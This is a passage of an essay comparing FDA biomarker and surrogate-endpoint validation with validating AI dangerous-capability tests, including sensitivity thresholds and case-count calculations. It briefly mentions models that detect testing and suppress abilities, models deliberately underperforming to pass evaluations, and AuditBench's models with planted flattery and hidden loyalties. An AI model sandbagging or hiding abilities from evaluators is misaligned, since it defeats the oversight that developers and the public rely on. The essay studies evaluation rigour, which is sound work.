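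The Institute of Medicine cites a similar result for lidocaine, another heart-rhythm drug. In an analysis of several trials, lidocaine cut the risk of a dangerous fast rhythm by a third while the death rate rose by a third. The Institute attributes most such failures to drugs acting on the body in ways unrelated to the surrogate.

The FDA's four questions might not have caught the error. In the mid-1980s, an applicant could have claimed that a drug would save an enormous number of lives, and might have said that the worst outcome of a bad surrogate was a useless drug. The 2016 framework still describes the risk of a failed surrogate mainly in those terms. CAST showed that a worse outcome was possible, in which a drug killed people while the test showed it working. More heart monitoring would not have helped, because the monitors measured the same extra beats and would have kept showing improvement.

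The more basic mistake was circular reasoning. Doctors thought it wrong to withhold the drugs because they expected the drugs to save lives, and they expected that because they trusted the surrogate. The supposed harm of waiting for better evidence therefore depended on an assumption that still needed proof. The patients on placebo turned out to be better off than those on the drugs.

### When urgency can excuse weak proof

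The FDA accepts uncertain surrogates for serious diseases. Under accelerated approval, introduced in 1992, it can approve a drug for its effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The FDA says these surrogates have a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data to count as validated.

One commenter on the proposed rule objected that early access to "promising" drugs is not the same as early access to drugs that work. The FDA agreed that giving gravely ill people a lot of ineffective drugs would not help them, but it did not expect the rule to do that.

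The early record in cancer is hard to interpret. Trials often used tumour size as the surrogate, and doubt about whether patients benefited was tolerated because the disease was so serious. According to the National Academies' *The Biomarker Evaluation Process*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's 2010 report, only about a quarter of the accelerated approvals for cancer drugs between 1992 and 2004 had become regular approvals, yet all of the drugs were still on the market. The other three-quarters may still have helped patients, since a missing or unfinished trial leaves that question open, but patients had been taking some of these drugs for years without an answer.

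The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* leaves out any surrogate that supported an accelerated approval if later trials did not show the expected benefit, but this safeguard works only if someone finishes those trials.

Weak evidence also appears outside emergencies. Wallach's group looked for pooled analyses of trials that used surrogate markers in more than three dozen chronic diseases other than cancer, including gout and type 2 diabetes. They found none for 59% of the markers, and few of the analyses they found reported strong evidence of a link with patients' outcomes, according to MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals*. The FDA may have had other evidence for some of these markers, but urgency is a poor explanation for weak evidence in a disease like gout, which people usually live with for decades.

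Urgency is a better reason to accept weaker evidence when researchers will go on to measure the outcome that matters. The Biomarkers Consortium's example of a lower standard, choosing participants for a trial in an untreatable disease, is fairly safe for this reason. If the biomarker picks the wrong patients, the trial may fail, but researchers can still measure whether the patients live or die. When a trial relies on a surrogate endpoint, researchers may never measure that outcome. Early approval can still turn out well, as it did for the HIV drugs that reached patients quickly based on cell counts and viral load, so a ban on uncertain surrogates would also have harmed patients.

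It also matters who bears the error. A patient with an untreatable cancer would suffer from either a bad drug or a delay, so that patient has a fair claim to decide how much doubt to accept. The argument is weaker when one group gains from speed and another is hurt by the mistake. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model could not help a team build a novel weapon, the company and its customers would benefit from an earlier release, while the dead might include people who had never used the model. A developer could fairly cite benefits to users as a reason to accept some uncertainty, but it could not treat those users' willingness to take a risk as consent from everyone else. It can restrict a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't reverse deaths that have already happened.

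## Calculating how accurate the test must be

Neither the FDA nor the Biomarkers Consortium specifies a number for how much evidence a given risk requires. But when a test gives a yes-or-no result and people will take one of two actions, they can use simple algebra to calculate the required accuracy from how likely danger is and how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Both have to be estimated, so the result is only as reliable as those estimates.

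Cancer researchers can already plan studies this way. In *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers*, Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2016) calculated target sensitivity and specificity from how common the disease is and how the benefit of catching a case compares with the harm of a false alarm. They found that researchers rarely had justified targets. They also wanted any biomarker that met its target to go on to studies of patient outcomes.

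### When a negative result justifies release

Suppose a developer has an evaluation for one dangerous ability. It will add safeguards to any model that tests positive, and release any model that tests negative without them. (The evaluation is hypothetical, and all its numbers are illustrative.) Five quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the model is dangerous, as judged before the test.
- Se is the test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it flags.
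- Sp is its specificity, the share of harmless models it leaves unflagged.
- C is the cost of putting safeguards on a harmless model, including lost sales and legitimate users turned away.
- L is the cost of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, over and above any harm it would do with them.

A negative result can mean that the model is dangerous and the test missed it, which has probability p(1 − Se). Or it can mean that the model is harmless and the test correctly left it alone, which has probability (1 − p)Sp. Releasing the model costs L in the first case, and adding safeguards costs C in the second. Release is therefore the cheaper choice, on average, when p(1 − Se) × L is no more than (1 − p)Sp × C. Dividing both sides gives the rule:

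> p(1 − Se) / ((1 − p)Sp) ≤ C / L

The left side is the odds that a model is dangerous after testing negative, and the right side is the highest odds the developer should accept.

Doctors have used this kind of reasoning for decades. According to *The threshold model revisited*, Pauker and Kassirer built their model to find the probability of disease at which treating a patient is as good as not treating them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same rule for deciding whether to deploy an AI model.

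The rule sorts models into dangerous and harmless, although real danger comes in degrees. It also uses average losses, so a 1% chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 10. A society that cares more about avoiding catastrophe than about reducing the average loss should use a larger L. L also has to include harm to people who never use the model, or the developer will calculate a standard that protects only itself and its customers.

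The assumption most likely to fail is that the test works as well on the new model as it did on the models used to validate it. A model that can detect when it is being tested might suppress an ability that the earlier models displayed.

### The same test at two levels of stakes

If p = 0.10, about 100 of every 1,000 models like the one under test are dangerous and 900 are harmless. If Sp = 0.80, the test falsely flags 180 of the harmless models and leaves the other 720 unflagged.

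If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 20 times as bad as putting needless safeguards on a harmless one, the developer can accept at most one dangerous model for every 20 harmless ones it releases without safeguards. With 720 harmless models released this way, the test can miss at most 36 of the 100 dangerous models, so it must catch at least 64. If the release is 1,000 times as bad, the test can miss only 0.72 on average, and the required sensitivity rises to 99.3%.

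Solving the rule for sensitivity gives the general version:

> Se ≥ 1 − (C / L) × Sp × (1 − p) / p

In the first case, even a test with 64% sensitivity is good enough to act on. Without a test, the odds of danger are 1 to 9, and the developer should add safeguards to every model. A negative result lowers the odds to 1 to 20, which is just low enough for the developer to leave the safeguards out.

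### How many dangerous models it takes to prove it

The developer also has to show that its test is this sensitive, which means trying it on models already known to be dangerous. If the test's true sensitivity is Se, the chance that it catches all of n independent cases is Se multiplied by itself n times. The developer needs enough cases that a test below the standard would have at most a 5% chance of catching them all. With no misses, that number is:

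> n = ln(0.05) / ln(Se)

For a sensitivity of 64%, n is about 7. For the higher standard, it is about 415 (using the unrounded 99.28%). *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on the risks from AI agents, traces this method of setting limits based on zero failures back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934.

Both figures apply only if the test catches every dangerous model. If it misses one, the developer needs 12 cases for the lower standard and about 660 for the higher one. A test that only just meets the higher standard would almost certainly miss at least one of the 415 cases. To have an 80% chance of catching them all, it would need a true sensitivity of about 99.95%.

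The developer can't get to 415 by asking one dangerous model 415 questions. That would show how reliably the test catches that model, but almost nothing about how reliably it catches others. Kaur warns of a similar mistake in red-teaming, where an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

### Why so few known-dangerous models exist

If one model in ten is dangerous, a developer would have to examine about 4,150 models in depth to find 415 dangerous ones. Examining even one is expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the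 time, and the rest could use only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their success. It would therefore still have been unclear whether to label those models "dangerous" or "harmless" for a validation study, and the trial would have supplied at most a few labels.

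Labels also go out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reexamined the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In their analysis, models from 2026 recommended the right DNA fragments and assembly method where the earlier ones had not. The trial's result therefore does little to show whether a current model is harmless.

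Developers have good reasons not to settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic was prudent to apply safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, but doing so without settling the question left no confirmed case against which to check a test.

Medicine has a milder version of this problem. The FDA acknowledges that some biomarkers have no good standard to measure them against, and recommends considering all the available data for these. Those data can support a judgement, but they don't supply the confirmed cases that the calculation needs.

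Researchers can also make test cases by deliberately training a bad behaviour into a model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models in *AuditBench*, where earlier work had offered only a handful. But the 56 share just 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, and all use the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. A test that misses one model trained to flatter may well miss the others. Kaur gives the usual correction for related cases, which divides their number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is how strongly results within a group agree. With groups of four and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the 56 models count as about 22 independent ones.

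The best of the 13 tool sets that Sheshadri and colleagues tried led an automated investigator to the planted behaviour in 58% of runs. That is below even the 64% standard, but the comparison is rough because the investigator had to identify the behaviour, not just raise an alarm, and it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. I worry more about how unevenly that tool set performed.

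The test succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents describing the behaviour, but the implied rate for models trained with demonstrations of it was only about 31%. A test's sensitivity therefore depends on how a model became dangerous, and nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour most resembles behaviour that arises on its own.

Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 models with hidden decision rules and found that the original training had made them worse at chat and made their written reasoning much less natural. Some damage leaves traces that make the behaviour too easy to find. But one tool for reading a model's internal activity worked better on models that had stayed closer to normal, so a developer can't assume that planted cases always make a test look more accurate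 than it is.

### Two tests in a row

Developers can save money by running a cheap test on every model and a better test only on the models that the first one flags, as OpenAI does when it follows a high score with a deep dive. If the two tests make their errors independently, the pair's sensitivity is the product of the individual sensitivities, Se1 × Se2. If the first test catches 90% of dangerous models and the second catches 99%, together they catch 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%.

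Of the 100 dangerous models in the earlier example, the first test misses ten and the second misses about one more. A perfect second test would catch only about one more model, because the ten that the first test misses never reach the second.

Models that the first test clears can be riskier than models that it flags and specialists then clear using the second test. Suppose the first test has a specificity of 80% and the second 95%. The first test clears 10 dangerous models and 720 harmless ones, odds of 1 to 72. The second clears about 0.9 dangerous models and 171 harmless ones, odds of 1 to 190. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 100 times as bad as adding needless safeguards to a harmless one, safeguards are justified when the odds exceed 1 to 100. The developer can therefore release the models that specialists cleared without safeguards, but should add safeguards to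 those that the first test cleared.

*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) simulated the same trade-off for COVID-19. It assumed a rapid test with 70% sensitivity, a laboratory test with 90%, and 100,000 people, of whom 20,000 were infected. Using the laboratory test only to confirm positive rapid tests cut false alarms from 2,400 to 48 but missed 7,400 infections. Using it instead to retest people with negative rapid tests raised sensitivity to 97% and missed 600 infections, but produced 3,952 false alarms.

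For the hypothetical AI tests, retesting the negatives would raise sensitivity to 99.9%, enough to meet the standard when L is 1,000 times C. But the developer would have to run the expensive test on 730 of 1,000 models, compared with 270 if it retested only the flagged ones.

The 99.9% also depends on the two tests missing different models. If every dangerous model that the second test misses also gets past the first, the pair catches only 99% and fails the standard. Researchers have seen models deliberately underperform in experiments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a model that does this could get past both tests.

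A first test can produce many false alarms if each one leads only to another test, but it must produce few misses if a negative result ends the inquiry. The developer can lower the cutoff score to get fewer misses in exchange for more false alarms, but this helps only up to a point. If a lower cutoff halves the specificity from 80% to 40%, the test clears half as many harmless models, and the rule then allows only half as many misses.

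### How the answer moves

The required sensitivity depends heavily on p and L. These illustrative figures are for a specificity of 80%. The number in brackets is how many independent dangerous cases a test must catch, without missing any, to prove that it meets each standard.

| Chance of danger before the test | L is 20 times C | L is 100 times C | L is 1,000 times C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No test needed | 20.8% (2) | 92.1% (37) |
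| 10% | 64% (7) | 92.8% (41) | 99.3% (415) |
| 50% | 96% (74) | 99.2% (373) | 99.92% (3,744) |

In the top-left cell, danger is already unlikely enough to justify release. The next cell is barely different, since a test that flagged 20% of models at random would have a sensitivity of 20%. A developer that argues for a low p therefore relies mostly on that estimate, and needs evidence for it as much as for the test.

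An unchanged test can also stop being good enough. If newer models are more capable and p rises from 10% to 50%, the standard in the first column of the table rises from 64% to 96%.

Cruz and Korthauer (2025), in *Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients*, found this effect in a real blood test for cancer. British guidelines refer patients for investigation when their risk of cancer is at least 3%, which implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. About 30% of patients with suspected lung cancer had cancer, so a test would need a sensitivity above 92.8% to rule out referral, even if it never raised a false alarm. Only 3.7% of patients with suspected gynaecological cancer had it, so a highly specific test with a sensitivity of 30% could be useful. The blood test caught 49.1% of cancers in the gynaecological group, its lowest rate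 in any group, but was still probably worth using there.

### When nobody knows p or L

Doctors can count cancers to estimate p. An AI developer has no such count for a new ability, and estimates of L for a catastrophe could differ by a factor of thousands. The developer can still report how far a negative result lowers the odds of danger. If the test has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a negative result divides those odds by Sp / (1 − Se), which is 8. Someone who puts p at 10% would then accept release if L is at most 72 times C, while someone who puts p at 50% would accept it only if L is at most 8 times C, so they can see that their disagreement is about p.

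*Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* describes two ways to choose without p when no probability is credible. One is the maximin criterion, which picks the action with the best worst case. If a dangerous model would do more harm than C even with safeguards, the worst case is always a dangerous model, and maximin favours safeguards on every model unless the test never misses. This policy is defensible, but the evaluation then plays no role in the decision.

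The minimax-regret criterion compares each action with the best one for the true situation, then picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Putting safeguards on every model costs at most C more than necessary. Following the test costs an average of (1 − Se) × L more than necessary if the model is dangerous, so the test is worth following when (1 − Se) × L is less than C. If L is 20 times C, the required sensitivity is 95%, which would take 59 cases to prove. If L is 1,000 times C, it is 99.9%, which would take 2,995. Although the criterion leaves out p, with a specificity of 80% it sets the same standard as assuming that 44% of models are dangerous.

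Minimax regret still requires a value for L relative to C, which no calculation can supply. Kaur wants developers to publish, with each negative result, the cost ratio and prior odds they used, so that outsiders can substitute their own figures and see whether the release still looks justified.

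## Choosing the kind and amount of evidence

An applicant who knows that a test needs 90% sensitivity still has to work out how to prove it, and few applicants have hundreds of confirmed cases. They are more likely to have some rat studies, frozen blood from an old trial, a handful of published papers and a plausible account of the biology. The applicant and the FDA then have to decide which of these matter for the proposed use and how good each one has to be. The Biomarkers Consortium's 2016 framework includes an evidence map, which sorts the evidence into kinds and describes a strong and a weak version of each.

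### The evidence map, row by row

| Kind of evidence | High | Minimal |
|---|---|---|
| Assay | Regulators have cleared or approved it for diagnosing patients | The applicant has shown that it works well enough for this use |
| Scientific understanding | Established causal links between the disease, the treatment and the biomarker | Gaps in the causal links, or doubt about exactly what the assay detects |
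| Biological performance | Little chance of a false result | Better than the current standard |
| Prospective studies | A focused randomised trial of adequate size, plus a study that confirms it | A small or exploratory trial in a narrow subgroup, with many measures and no correction for them |
| Retrospective studies | A well-controlled pooled analysis of a large population, or several studies that independently agree | An existing analysis, with other existing studies that support it |
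| Statistical link to patients' outcomes | Conclusive across several studies | Reported in the literature |
| Usefulness of the cutoff for decisions | Significantly better than the current standard | Similar or slightly better |

An assay is the procedure that measures the biomarker. If regulators have already cleared it for diagnosis, someone outside the company has checked it. The consortium doesn't require clearance for qualification. It accepts a simple, lightly tested assay while researchers are still exploring what a biomarker can show. But by the time an applicant seeks qualification, the assay must be reliable enough for the proposed use.

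Scientific understanding covers why the biomarker changes. For the invented kidney protein, strong evidence would show that injured tubule cells release it into the urine and that little else does. Weak evidence might show only that its level rises, for unknown reasons, when kidneys are damaged. A good explanation makes a chance finding less likely, but it shouldn't count for much on its own. Cardiologists had a convincing reason to expect that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives, but CAST showed that it didn't.

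Biological performance is how the biomarker behaves when the event it should detect occurs. The kidney protein should rise more after a higher dose of a toxic drug, at about the time the damage occurs. It should respond to drugs that injure the tubules in different ways, ideally in more than one species, and it should not rise when a drug injures the liver. The two entries in this row are hard to compare because one is an absolute standard and the other is relative. A marker could be much more accurate than creatinine and still give many false results, or it could be right almost every time and still be no better than an excellent existing test.

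Researchers plan prospective studies in advance, while retrospective studies reuse existing data. The consortium also ranks study designs. Systematic reviews, which gather all the relevant studies, rank first, followed by randomised trials. Cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time, rank lower, and case-control studies, which compare people who have a condition with people who don't, rank last. Case-control studies often make a test look more accurate than it is, because it is easier to tell very sick people from very healthy ones than to classify the patients in between.

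The last two rows are separate because the protein could be statistically linked to injury without being useful for making decisions. In a large enough study, injured volunteers might have a clearly higher average level of the protein than uninjured ones, yet the two groups could overlap so much that no cutoff would separate them well.

The map has no column for moderate evidence, although the consortium expects that level for enrichment and for a safety marker that researchers add to the usual ones. An applicant with either of these uses has to work out with the FDA what evidence would fall between the map's two descriptions.

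### Agreeing on the level before judging the data

The consortium designed a grid for that discussion. In each row, the applicant lists a kind of evidence and enters how strong it thinks that evidence must be for the proposed use. FDA staff can change those entries during early consultations. Once both sides agree, the required levels stay fixed until the FDA decides on qualification or the use changes. The applicant also marks whether its current evidence of each kind is above, at or below the agreed level, and the two sides return to the grid as new data arrive.

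Setting the evidence requirement in advance keeps the FDA from asking for a bigger study just because it dislikes a result, and keeps the company from arguing afterwards that a disappointing study was enough for the intended use.

A grid for the kidney protein, used alongside creatinine in healthy adults, might look like this. (The entries are invented, like the protein.)

| Kind of evidence | Level agreed for this use | What the company has | Position |
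|---|---|---|---|
| Assay | Repeatable results at several trial sites | Repeatable results in one laboratory | Below |
| Scientific understanding | Evidence that injured tubule cells release the protein | Evidence from rats and human tissue | At |
| Biological performance | Earlier rise than creatinine for three toxic drugs in rats | Earlier rise for five | Above |
| Type of study | One study in healthy adults and one in patients taking a drug known to injure tubules | The study in healthy adults | Below |
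| Statistics | A cutoff that works in a second group of people | A cutoff from the first group only | Below |

Testing the fifth toxic drug in rats does not reduce the need for the missing patient study. Without a grid, the company might be tempted to test a sixth, since rat studies are cheaper than patient studies.

When evidence falls short, the consortium lets the applicant either collect more or narrow the use to fit the evidence it has. *Perspectives on statistical strategies for the regulatory biomarker qualification process* (Hendrix, Mogg and colleagues, 2021) builds the same flexibility into a six-step plan. The applicant starts with an initial context of use, collects the existing evidence, looks for data or stored specimens that could fill the gaps, chooses the analyses, and estimates the risks and benefits. It doesn't settle the final wording of the context of use until the sixth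 step.

Narrowing a test's use to fit the results is practical but risky. A company whose protein worked only in women under 40 could rewrite the use to cover only them, but the result in that group may have been luck. The narrower claim therefore needs fresh data, even though it looks more modest than the original.

### Showing that the test measures accurately

Under the FDA's 2018 draft, analytical validation includes what happens before the sample reaches the machine. A table in the National Academies' chapter on evaluating biomarkers lists dozens of things that can shift a reading, including the patient's posture and last meal, how long the tourniquet stayed on, the width of the needle and whether light reached the tube.

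Applicants therefore need to follow a fixed protocol for collecting, storing and processing samples in every study they rely on. Suppose a company measured the kidney protein in fresh urine from injured patients and in urine from healthy volunteers that had been frozen for five years. If the protein breaks down in storage, the volunteers' readings would be low even if the protein had nothing to do with injury.

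For a scan, preparing and positioning the patient takes the place of sample handling. The FDA also recommends recording reagent lots and software versions, because a change in either can alter the results. Interpretation needs checking too, since two radiologists can measure the same kidney and get different volumes.

How much error is acceptable depends on how well existing methods perform, how much the biomarker varies naturally, and how small a change would affect the decision. The Biomarkers Consortium's example of an assay with 40% total error, adequate for one trial and unsuitable for another, turns on natural variation. Some rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose 40% total error means random error with a standard deviation of 20%, and researchers want to detect a 20% difference between two arms of a trial. For the usual 80% chance of detecting it, the number of patients in each arm is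 about:

> n = 16 × (natural variation² + assay error²) / difference²

| Natural variation (standard deviation) | Patients per arm with this assay | Patients per arm with a perfect assay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 16 |
| 30% | 52 | 36 |
| 60% | 160 | 144 |

If the researchers can recruit 40 patients per arm, the assay is good enough for the first population but not for the second, which needs a better assay. In the third, even a perfect assay would fail, because the patients differ too much from one another for this biomarker to be useful in a trial that small. An applicant who gets a poor result should find out whether the problem is the assay or the variation among patients before paying for a new assay.

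### Showing that the measurement means something

The FDA considers the strongest evidence for clinical validation to be a prospective study designed for this purpose and large enough to answer the question. It also accepts many other sources, including registries, case reports and, in some situations, published literature alone. It does not require clinical trial data for every use.

Many applicants reuse old trials because a new one can take years. If a trial stored its participants' urine, a company can later measure the kidney protein in it and compare the levels with what happened to each person. This can be good evidence if the company writes down its analysis plan before it looks at the data. Otherwise, it could try several cutoffs, outcomes and subgroups, then report the combination that worked. Applicants who rely on published papers face a similar temptation, and the FDA wants them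 to set the rules for including a study before they search.

Testing many biomarkers at once creates a problem called multiplicity. If a company tests 20 proteins that have no link to injury, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will (assuming their results are independent). The highest-scoring protein will also seem more strongly linked to injury than it is, because the company picked it for its score. The FDA asks applicants to correct for multiplicity in their analysis and warns them against relying too heavily on p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no link.

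The reverse mistake is also common, according to the Biomarkers Consortium. Researchers run a study too small to detect a link, find nothing significant, and conclude that no link exists.

Cutoffs have a similar weakness, because the best cutoff in one group of patients usually performs less well in the next. The FDA suggests first establishing how the outcome varies across the full range of the biomarker, since splitting people into "high" and "low" throws away information. The applicant can then compare several cutoffs and choose one that suits the decision. The best check on that cutoff is a second, independent set of data, which can also help expose subgroup results and top-ranked proteins that only looked good by chance.

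Missing samples can also distort the result. If only a trial's large teaching hospitals stored urine, and they treated the sickest patients, the link in their data may not hold elsewhere.

The proposed use determines how much evidence an applicant needs. Hendrix and colleagues want evidence from the population the biomarker is meant for, or a reasonably similar one, and extra support before anyone extends a biomarker from one class of drugs to another. A safety marker may be easier to extend than a surrogate endpoint, because drugs that work in quite different ways can injure the same organ, while each new class may affect patients in ways that the surrogate doesn't capture.

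### Judging a new test against a flawed one

All these studies assume that researchers know which patients were injured. For kidney injury in drug trials, they usually decide this from serum creatinine. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine from the blood, so a rising level suggests they are working less well. But the Institute of Medicine notes that creatinine rises above the normal range only after significant damage. ADLM, a professional body for laboratory medicine, adds that the change comes late and depends on how much creatinine the body produces as well as how much the kidneys clear.

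Suppose 100 of 1,000 trial participants have kidney injuries. Creatinine detects 50 of them and also rises in 45 uninjured people. A new marker flags all 100 injured people and nobody else. Researchers who treat creatinine as the truth will count 95 people as injured, of whom the new marker caught only 50. They will report that the new marker has a sensitivity of 53%, when its true sensitivity is 100%. They will also treat the 50 injuries that only the new marker found as false alarms.

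If creatinine is the reference standard, a new marker that always gave the same results as creatinine, including the errors, would score 100% on both sensitivity and specificity. Comparing new tests against a flawed standard can therefore favour the one that adds the least information.

The researcher Parikh points out in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, that a new test can't appear better than the old one as long as researchers treat the old one's results as the truth. Parikh and his colleagues followed patients whose creatinine was normal but whom they classified as having hidden kidney injury. If such patients later have worse outcomes than others with normal creatinine, at least some of the apparent false alarms were real injuries. But following patients takes time, and people with a raised marker might do worse because they were sicker to begin with.

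Researchers can examine animals' kidney tissue under a microscope, which is a much better standard than creatinine, but taking tissue from trial volunteers is rarely practical. They can also study patients who need a drug known to damage kidneys, since some of those patients are likely to be injured. Each approach has a different weakness, so an applicant does best to combine them. There is a good case for a marker that matches the tissue damage in rats, rises in patients on a toxic drug and predicts later kidney trouble, even if it often disagrees with creatinine.

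AI developers have the same difficulty when they check a cheap test against an expensive one. If OpenAI's specialists fail to draw out a model's dangerous ability in a deep dive, an automated test that correctly flagged the model will seem to have raised a false alarm. The company might then raise the test's cutoff score and make it less accurate.

### Why the level has no number

The main weakness of the approach is that the required level depends on negotiation, because neither the consortium nor the FDA sets a number.

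The consortium attributes this to the difficulty of quantifying benefit, risk and the value of each data source. An applicant can address benefit and risk by estimating how much worse one kind of error is than the other and calculating a target sensitivity from that. The value of a data source is harder to quantify because there is no accepted measure of how much a rat study should count relative to a cohort of 500 patients, or a well-understood mechanism relative to a second trial.

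The Institute of Medicine's committee also considered a checklist and rejected it as infeasible. It reasoned that every combination of biomarker and use is different, so reviewers have no precisely matching past case to consult. It had never seen an evaluation of a biomarker that was valid for every use, and did not expect to. That is a good argument against setting the same number for all biomarkers, but it doesn't rule out setting one for a particular biomarker and use.

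Companies complained about unpredictability before the framework existed. *Industry perspectives on biomarker qualification* (Lavezzari and Womack, 2015) reports a survey in which 24 drug and biotechnology companies rated the obstacles to qualification. For several kinds of biomarker, including those for acute liver and kidney injury in patients, they rated regulatory complexity as a bigger obstacle than the science or the technology. Lavezzari and Womack, who worked for the two trade associations that paid for the survey, called for "consistently agreed-upon levels of evidence". They were encouraged that the companies broadly agreed on which kinds of study different uses required. But agreeing that a use needs a prospective study is much easier than agreeing on how large the study must be.

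The complaint and the slow progress both continued after the framework. Friends of Cancer Research reports that 61 biomarker projects had entered the programme by July 2025, and that about half had not got past the letter of intent. Its *Data Driven Insights the Biomarker Qualification Program Takeaways and Recommendations* reports that developers took a median of 31 months to prepare a qualification plan, or 47 months for a surrogate endpoint. The FDA then took a median of 14 months to review a plan, against a target of seven. Uncertainty about the standard probably accounts for some of the slow progress, but these figures don't show how much is due to difficult science or a shortage of reviewers instead.

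Altar and colleagues tried more detailed grades in 2008. Their evidence map, which the Institute of Medicine reproduces, has seven kinds of evidence and seven grades from D to A. For the link to patients' outcomes, a biomarker gets a grade near the bottom if it is only associated with the outcome in untreated patients. It gets a C if it tracked the effect of treatment with another class of drug, and a higher grade if it did so for the class in question. To get an A, it must track treatment effects consistently across several classes and account for most of the disease's effect.

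A committee would first agree on the use, the possible benefits and harms, and how much risk was tolerable. It would then set the grade the biomarker had to reach. Altar and colleagues tried the process with a panel of experts at a workshop and found it useful.

The Biomarkers Consortium complained that this map neglected the context of use. That is true of the map, although the complaint is a little unfair because the process began with the use. Two of the seven rows concern how the biomarker interacts with a drug's target or responds to the drug's mechanism. Those rows matter for a biomarker used to tell whether a drug is working, but they have little bearing on one that researchers measure before treatment to choose trial participants.

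The consortium's simplified 2016 map also omits Altar and colleagues' useful descriptions of the steps between weak and strong evidence. Neither map has a rule for combining the rows, so reviewers still have to decide whether an A for biology can make up for a C on outcomes.

Precedents could make the negotiation more predictable. Duke-Margolis recommends public case examples, and the FDA already publishes its reviews of the biomarkers it has qualified. But successful applications show only that a certain amount of evidence was enough, not whether less would have been enough. Failed and withdrawn applications would help show how much evidence is needed, but Friends of Cancer Research reports that nobody systematically collects the lessons from them.

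An applicant can also propose its own thresholds for sensitivity and specificity. The FDA's draft mentions such thresholds as one way to support a biomarker's link to an outcome, though the agency sets none itself. The company with the kidney protein could commit in its qualification plan to detecting at least 80% of tubule injuries in a second group of patients, and explain how it based that figure on the harm of a missed injury and of a false alarm. The FDA might ask for 90%, but the two sides would be debating a specific figure before either had seen the result.

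## How biomarkers earned narrow uses first and wider ones later

It is easier to agree on how much evidence is enough when an applicant asks for a modest use first. The FDA's 2018 draft guidance describes a strategy in which an applicant qualifies a biomarker first for choosing doses, then as an endpoint in a trial, and finally as a surrogate endpoint. Each step requires more evidence than the one before.

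Suppose a blood protein rises when patients' joints are inflamed. To choose doses of an anti-inflammatory drug, researchers need to know that the protein falls when patients take the drug, and falls further at higher doses. If the protein is a poor guide, they may take the wrong dose into the next trial, but that trial can still show whether patients improve. To use the protein as an endpoint when deciding whether a drug deserves a larger trial, they need evidence that patients whose levels fall also tend to have less pain and joint damage. As a surrogate endpoint, the protein could get a drug approved before anyone has measured pain or joint damage. For that use, the company would need trials of several drugs showing that a drug's effect on the protein predicts its effect on those outcomes.

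FDA staff had already argued in July 2015 that a biomarker should face more scrutiny as it moves from exploratory work to use in decisions, as Lavezzari and Womack noted. The agency's decisions show how this has worked in practice.

### Six kidney proteins in healthy volunteers

In October 2018 the FDA qualified a panel of six urinary proteins that can rise when a drug injures the kidney's tubules. It was the first clinical safety biomarker the agency had qualified, according to BioCentury's *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker* (2018). Researchers may use the panel in phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers when they already have reason to suspect that a drug will injure the tubules. They must use it alongside the traditional kidney tests.

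The FDA's *Qualification Decision and Executive Summary* sets out the calculation. For each volunteer, researchers divide the level of each protein by the creatinine in the same urine sample. They compare the result with the volunteer's level before the drug, which gives six ratios, and take the geometric mean of the six. They then take the geometric mean across everyone in the group:

> group result = (all the ratios multiplied together)^(1 / (6 × number of volunteers))

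A table shows how likely an equally large group of untreated healthy people would be to score as high as the group being tested. A high score therefore means the group looks unlike healthy volunteers. It does not prove kidney injury, and the panel has no cutoff for injury.

The human evidence was thin. One study enrolled 89 healthy volunteers at a single site and gave them no drug. The applicants analysed samples from 76 of them, taken about three weeks apart, to measure how much the proteins normally vary. The other study covered 39 patients with mesothelioma, a cancer that often affects the lining of the lungs. Of these, 35 received cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys, and 13 developed clinical signs of kidney injury. The investigators designed that study to find the highest tolerable dose of chemotherapy, not to test the panel, and collected samples at inconsistent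 times. The applicants also cited animal studies and published papers.

Thirteen injured patients are too few to show that a test has high sensitivity. Even if a test had caught all 13, the zero-miss calculation would show only that its sensitivity was probably above 79%. Nobody had checked the panel's thresholds in a second dataset. The best time to collect urine after a dose was also unknown, so researchers could miss an injury by sampling too early or too late.

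The FDA dealt with these gaps mainly by restricting the use. The mesothelioma patients had results outside the healthy range even before treatment, so the agency limited the panel to healthy volunteers. It also refused to qualify the panel for monitoring individuals. A group result is a poor way to protect one person. If one protein rises eightfold in one of ten volunteers and the other five proteins stay level, that volunteer's combined result rises by only 41%. If the other nine volunteers are unaffected, the group's result rises by about 3.5%. The FDA therefore tells researchers to investigate any markedly high reading in one person, whatever the group result.

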